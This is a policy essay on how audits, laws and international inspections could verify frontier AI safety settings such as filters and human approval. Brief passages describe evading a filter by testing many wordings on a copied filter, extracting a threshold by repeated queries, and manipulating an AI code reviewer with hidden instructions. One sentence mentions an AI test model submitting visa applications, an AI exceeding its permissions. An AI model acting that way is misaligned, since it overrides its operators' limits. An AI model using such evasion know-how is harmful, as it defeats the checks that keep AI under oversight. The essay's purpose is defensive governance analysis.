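The wording on outside audits is also weak for verifying safety settings. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord as calling for checks on whether controls "are operating as intended". If a company intends its filter to block only requests with a risk score above 0.60, a filter that does so is operating as intended, however many dangerous requests get through. The auditor could object only if the company had declared something stricter.

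The auditors' reports go to the company's own directors. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer keeps its settings strict if it is confident enough that its rivals are doing the same. It cannot get that confidence from a report that only a rival's directors read. The accord lets companies publish their audits but doesn't require it.

### Who counts as an auditor

The accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't define who qualifies. OpenAI presents its pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If the pilots do meet them, a six-week visit to examine a handful of models may satisfy the accord as well as a year-long audit of the whole company.

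Professional auditors have criticised this gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor might have helped design the controls under review, or might accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' own work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit if customers or governments required accreditation, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the accord.

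Personal ties are harder to regulate than commercial ones because few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked at the companies that develop them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading developers. METR says it takes no money from those developers. However, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

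These ties don't mean METR's findings were wrong, and METR has reported conclusions its hosts might have preferred to avoid. But even the appearance of a conflict of interest makes a report less useful to rivals who cannot see the evidence behind it.

Accreditation could help by checking an auditor's competence and impartiality. California legislation from September 2026 would create a framework for third-party AI assessors, and an expert quoted by CIO Dive called it a first step towards a system with more required audits. But an accrediting body needs agreed methods to test auditors against, and *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but there are no comparable rules for how strict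 a biology filter should be.

### What the law requires

The main laws give outsiders less access than the accord promises, but they have penalties.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Must an outsider check the safeguards? | Do the rules reach individual settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes, but the terms of the audit are undefined | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Only if the developer writes them into its safety framework |
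| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Usually, for companies that signed the code | The regulator receives the system prompt |

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Lawfare). The law that followed, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a frontier model, developers must also publish a report that describes the role of any outside evaluators (FPF's *California's SB 53*). A developer that used none could apparently say so and still comply.

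Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend this approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The campaign group ARI is more critical. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

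SB 53 can still apply to a setting indirectly. Suppose a large developer's framework promises that its biology filter will block every request with a risk score above 0.30. If the developer quietly raises the threshold to 0.60, it has violated its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so rivals would at least learn that the promise had become weaker. The law covers only catastrophic risks, so it normally wouldn't apply to a setting such as human approval for ordinary payments.

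New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to the Californian model. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Singer and colleagues.

The European Union's rules go furthest on both outside checks and safety settings. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It also lets the EU's AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires independent external evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified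 evaluator. Signatories also send the AI Office a report that includes the model's system prompt and the topics it should refuse to help with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The AI Office therefore learns at least one setting directly from the company's report, which rivals don't see. But it learns only what the company declares, so it would have to use its testing powers to find out whether customers get the same prompt.

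In the United States, no federal law requires outsiders to check a frontier developer's safeguards. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a government testing programme before deployment. Testers could ask for the code and weights, and presumably read any settings stored there. *The Great American AI Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, is a discussion draft, meant to gather comments before a bill is introduced. Any bill that has not passed by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027 will lapse. In September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed legislation.

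The state laws hold developers to their own frameworks, so the laws are no stricter than what those frameworks promise. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria, including whether outsiders verify that planned safeguards are strong enough. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so even the best framework left out most of what the researchers were looking for. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. These totals also cover matters such as how companies identify new risks, so they are only a rough guide to verification.

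### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to go well beyond these laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. The plan was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, often because established companies shaped the rules. In September, Sacks had argued that safety was the developers' responsibility and that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

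The objection has some force. The cheapest audits cost about $300,000, which is trivial for Anthropic but a tenth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $3 million a year. Anthropic already has METR staff in its offices, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would change less for it than for most of its rivals. If the law copied Anthropic's arrangement, Anthropic would in effect have written the rules for its own inspection.

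A law can avoid most of the harm to start-ups by exempting them. California's heaviest duties, for example, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies are at least as likely to shape their own inspections without a law, because under the accord each company chooses its auditor and negotiates the terms. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to keep Anthropic and its rivals from deciding who may evaluate them, but a weaker reason to leave evaluation voluntary.

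### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years, but is sure to lose it after a bad report. Reporting honestly on a developer with bad results would cost the firm $1.5 million. If a softened report has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the penalty has to be at least $15 million to offset what the firm gains by softening it. If a supervisor re-examines a third of all audits and catches every softened report among them, a penalty of $4.5 million is enough.

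Softened reports also reduce the power of the audit. In the earlier illustration, cheating gained a developer 10 and the penalty was 40, so even an audit with no false alarms needed a power of at least 0.25. An auditor who finds 60% of cheats but reports only a quarter of those has a power of 0.15, which is too low to deter the developer in that illustration.

Financial auditing has dealt with this conflict for decades. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over the role after five years. It also introduced a *cooling-off period*, which bars a firm from auditing a client for a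 year after someone from the audit team takes a senior financial job there.

Evidence on whether such moves distort accounts is mixed. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that had former partners of their audit firm as executives or directors. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005), in *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality*, found no such pattern among companies that hired from their auditors. For AI, a long cooling-off period would also exclude many of the few qualified people. A narrower rule could stop evaluators from examining a recent employer but let them examine its rivals.

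There is stronger evidence for changing who pays the auditor. In the early 1970s, the credit-rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds during those years. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began to charge the companies.

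The best test of auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less.

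The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Smokestack readings are also easier to repeat than judgements about a company's safety culture, but many tests of safety settings can be repeated too. For example, if an auditor reports that a filter blocks 95% of a set of dangerous requests, a second team can send a similar set and compare the results.

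AI companies could create a central fund through an industry body that collects fees from every developer and assigns the auditors itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes discussions among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by fees from the firms it oversees, but no single firm can dismiss it, and a government agency supervises it. Without a government supervisor, an AI body's largest members might gain the same influence over it that a single client has over its auditor.

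### Who audits the auditors

The 2002 law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The board gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on those companies, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, appoints its members. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing these companies.

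*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect with those in countries whose governments did not allow inspections. Auditors who could face an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The possibility of inspection seems to make auditors more willing to report problems.

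It doesn't make them reliable. The board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose many difficult audits, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. But these were established firms applying detailed standards more than twenty years after the reform, and AI auditing doesn't yet have established firms or detailed standards.

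Supervision can also reduce the number of auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those firms tended to do worse work, so their clients often gained from the change. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier AI model, so losing even one or two could matter more.

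The supervisor also needs protection from the firms it inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly through people KPMG had hired from the board. They then reviewed and revised the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A supervisor of AI auditors would need to keep its inspection plans secret for the same reason that an auditor needs to keep its test questions from a developer.

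### Acting on a bad report

Under the accord, the directors on the board committee are the first to act on a bad report. They can order the company to tighten a filter, but they also have a duty to the business, which may lose customers as a result. If they do nothing, people outside the company may not find out.

In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders of the government's task force warned AI companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force is also building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, but it did not discuss any new rules at its first official meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts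 work with a 120-day clock*). It gave itself until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Faisal reports that, in the meantime, it will communicate with the companies about the accord through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

The government can act quickly. In June, an outsider's finding led it to impose the export controls that kept Anthropic's two newest models offline for almost three weeks, a far heavier penalty than any in the accord. But no published rule specified which findings would lead to a suspension. Companies that fear such a response have more reason to limit what auditors can see and publish.

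Legal penalties are more predictable, but they vary widely in size. By the earlier formula, an audit that catches 30% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest developers deters cheating only when the gain is no more than a quarter of the penalty. California's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, so the audit would deter cheating only for gains of up to $250,000, which is almost nothing to a frontier developer. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The same audit would then deter cheating for gains of up to $150 million, provided the regulator learned of the finding and imposed the full fine.

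Private lawsuits can add to the cost. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack. Such cases usually begin after someone has been harmed, whereas an audit is supposed to find the loose setting earlier.

American securities law has a procedure to stop directors from concealing an auditor's finding. If a financial auditor discovers a serious illegal act and management does not deal with it, the auditor reports to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission and send the auditor proof that it has done so. If the proof doesn't arrive, the auditor must inform the commission within another business day, even if the auditor resigns. An AI law could apply the same procedure when an auditor finds that a filter is set at 0.60 for large customers although the company declared 0.30.

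## Could rival states check each other's settings?

No regulator can punish the United States or China for concealing an auditor's finding, as a securities regulator can punish a company. A government that promised to run its AI systems under agreed settings would control the buildings, the chips and the police, and it could order the staff to lie or hide whole systems. Brundage and colleagues had this kind of agreement in mind when they designed AAL-4, their highest level of assurance.

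### Hidden sites and scattered chips

The alignment researcher who argued in 2021 for low alignment taxes doubted that enforcers could reach every secret site and scattered chip. For frontier models, this doubt applies much more to running a model than to training one.

Training takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a lot of power and cooling. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table combines their findings with a rough calculation of how long a hidden site would take to exceed a limit on training. Proposed agreements set that limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

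| Size in H100-equivalents | What might give the site away | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power and cooling needs | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | A water-cooling plant too big for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Little; hospitals and hotels have similar cooling units | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |

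The times assume that each chip runs at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. On these figures, nobody could break the looser limit from a basement, but someone could break the stricter one within weeks from a site that looks like an ordinary office.

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. If a state is trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which roughly caps the size of any hidden site. New chips are easier to track because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging they need and only three companies make the right kind of memory.

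Running a model takes far fewer chips. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, fits on eight H100s at reduced precision, so the 100 chips in a container could run a dozen copies with every filter off. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and concede that smaller deployments might also be dangerous. An agreement on settings could therefore cover large public services and known laboratories, but it would probably miss a small intelligence unit with a copy of the same model.

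### What an inspection gives away

A state that doesn't plan to cheat may still refuse inspections because of what else they would reveal. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections under an arms control deal must reveal enough to show whether a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

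In their model, a state that has promised not to arm can try to do so in secret. Each attempt costs it *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If an attempt fails, the other side discovers it with probability *τ*. Success is worth *G* to the cheating state, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. The deal saves the two sides a total of *S* by avoiding an arms race or a war, and this is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, a deal can work if

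[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The right side is then 5 and the left side is 2 + 18*τ*, so the chance of discovery has to be at least 17%. If spies and satellites give only a 10% chance, the deal needs inspectors. Suppose inspectors would raise the chance to 50%, but would also learn where the inspected state's defences are weak. If the inspecting state could then gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, the deal fails even though the chance of discovery is high enough.

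Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful naval limits covered only the largest warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements were limited to weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

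*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI and draws a warning from the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban, and the United States wanted seven. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley argues that AI could make such disputes worse. A state that fears espionage will restrict access, the remaining uncertainty will lead the other side to demand more access, and better analysis software will extract more secrets from whatever the inspectors collect.

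Some safety settings reveal more than others when inspected. A rival that confirms a model has no internet access learns little that would help it attack, but a filter is much more sensitive. A state with a copy of a rival's cyber filter could privately try millions of wordings until one got through, then use that wording on the live service. Running the same search on the live service would leave millions of suspicious requests in the company's logs. An attacker who sees a system prompt also learns which instructions to work around.

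Inspectors could ask yes-or-no questions instead of seeing the filter, but a series of answers can reveal its settings. Suppose the filter's threshold is a secret number between 0 and 1. An inspector could ask whether it is below 0.5, then whether it is below 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the first answer. Ten questions chosen this way would locate the threshold to within about a thousandth. The agreement should therefore fix the question in advance, for example "Is the threshold at or below 0.30?", and allow no others. Daley similarly wants designers to test what a monitoring system leaks when inspectors query it repeatedly or combine its answers with other data.

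The inspecting state has secrets too. Its best test questions about biological weapons or hacking might give the other side dangerous knowledge, or reveal which attacks the inspecting state fears most.

### Which proposals could reach a setting

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into checking that a state's declared activities follow the rules and checking that it has no large undeclared ones. A cheating state will look for the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres is of little use if a secret one is easy to build.

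Baker and colleagues list filters and checks on a model's output among the rules that states could in principle verify. But many of the proposed methods show only how much computing took place.

| Proposal | Could it verify a safety setting? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | No, only roughly how much computing took place | Possible to add to existing sites, but weak alone |
| Traffic records and repeated computations | Yes, for filters, prompts and model versions | Research |
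| Sealed, tamper-evident equipment | Not directly; it protects the other methods | Suitable enclosures still need development |
| Records signed by the AI chips | Yes, for software settings | Parts exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Chips that enforce limits | Possibly, if they run only approved software | Research; may need new chips |
| Inspectors on site | Yes, including human practices | Available once states agree |
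| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, if someone knows and talks | Available now; effectiveness unknown |

A power meter outside the chips gives a reading that the inspected state cannot easily falsify, but the energy needed for each operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could do at its declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. With several restrictions, such as letting inspectors repeat the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. The calculation assumes that all the declared work took place, so a meter would not reveal that a company had skipped its filter.

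**Traffic records and repeated computations.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. These records could help inspectors verify a setting. Suppose a state declares that a chatbot's filter blocks every request with a risk score above 0.30. Inspectors pick a recorded exchange at random, and the state runs the filter on the request again, using a small group of computers that both sides trust. If the filter scores the request at 0.40 but the record shows that the chatbot answered it, the declared setting was not in force.

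Baker and colleagues describe how two rival states might come to trust the same computers. The inspecting state supplies the machines and guards them against tampering, while the inspected state controls the room around them and checks everything that leaves. Small hardware differences can change a chatbot's wording when the computation is repeated, but they should matter less for a filter's score unless the score is very close to the threshold. The method does not cover undeclared sites.

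**Sealed equipment.** Seals and cameras can show whether someone has opened a server or replaced a recording device, but not what a filter does. Inspectors would also open a random sample of enclosures to look for hidden changes. Both sides need this protection because a recording device could contain a tool for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that rivals use the same simple, open designs and take some of the devices apart.

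AI chips could sign a record of the model, code and data they used, which would be remote attestation on a national scale. Researchers have extracted attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, and the inspected state would have far more resources than they did. It might also distrust chips designed by its rival. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

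Other designs would make a chip slow down unless it regularly received a new licence. If licences covered only approved software, the approved version could include a filter and its threshold, but every material update would then need approval. The greater difficulty is political, because a rival that issued the licences could cripple a country's AI industry by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of the inspected state's own chips could issue the licences while the rival watched, so that the rival would get information but could not block a licence.

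In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that giving inspectors physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. An inspector in a data centre could read a configuration file, watch an employee approve an action or order a test of the emergency stop. Unannounced visits would make it harder to prepare a special version for the inspection.

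States have been reluctant to use inspection powers even when they have them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no member has ever done so.

Scher also discusses having an AI system review a laboratory's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors never see the rest of the code. The same approach could work for configuration files. But both sides would have to trust the reviewer, and someone might manipulate it by hiding instructions in the files.

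**Whistleblowers.** An employee may know about a secret site, a false log or a disabled filter. Scher suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant from another country might also need asylum for their family.

Reports from insiders are probably more likely to expose hidden data centres than loosened settings, because fewer people need to know about a setting. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 100 people know about a secret site, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. If three engineers know about a loosened setting, the chance is only about 6%.

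### Confirming a property without seeing the design

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on it in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from nuclear weapons without learning anything about the weapons' design.

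A detector would measure the radiation from the container, and a computer would compare the results with agreed limits to check whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than a minimum amount, and whether its composition was typical of weapons. The detailed measurements would stay behind an *information barrier*, a combination of equipment and procedures that keeps secret data from the inspectors, who would see only green or red lights.

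The host feared that the device might leak secrets, and the inspectors feared that it might show green regardless of what was in the container. Both sides could test the device on harmless samples with known contents. They could also build several identical devices, choose one at random for the inspection and take another apart. The project produced prototypes, but the parties never put the system into routine use.

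Attested audits in a secure enclave work similarly, since the developer and the auditor never see each other's material. To check a rival's AI filter, the inspecting state could load 1,000 secret test requests into the enclave, and a green light would mean the filter had blocked at least 950.

The comparison with plutonium has limits. Inspectors can seal a container after measuring it, and a broken seal shows that someone has opened it. But a company can replace a filter in seconds, so inspectors would also need evidence from the live service, such as the traffic records described above. Rival states would also have to agree on which requests count as dangerous, whereas physicists already know what distinguishes weapons plutonium.

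### What companies and governments have agreed

Some people building frontier AI want governments to develop tools of this kind. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

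The letter calls for tools, not an immediate slowdown, and it concerns the pace of development more than safety settings. Developing those tools would still help with checking settings, because verifying either one requires trusted computers, tamper-evident equipment and ways to find hidden sites. But a programme that developed only ways to measure computing power would leave filters and human approval unchecked.

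The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on November 9. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and xAI are not listed. Neither are the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so the agreement cannot do much to reassure either of them about the other.

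The signatories of the Paris Call have published versions that differ on verification. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it.

Developers do make one commitment about a specific safety setting, promising mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The declaration doesn't say who will test these mechanisms, and it supports independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and consistent with existing practices. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks enforcement power.

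The United States and China are holding separate bilateral talks. In September, they proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a communication channel and hold another round of talks in November (Reuters, via Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). China seems to have made no public proposal for either country to inspect the other's AI systems.

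Governments would find it easier to agree on incident warnings than on inspections, because each could decide what to disclose. But a government could also stay silent about an incident that embarrassed it. Daley thinks verified warnings of large training runs are most plausible while neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. A state that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to warn its rival.

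The two countries could test verification methods together before agreeing on any limits. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles, and Daley suggests starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists could use these exercises to measure what each method detects, how quickly it gives a warning and which secrets it leaks.
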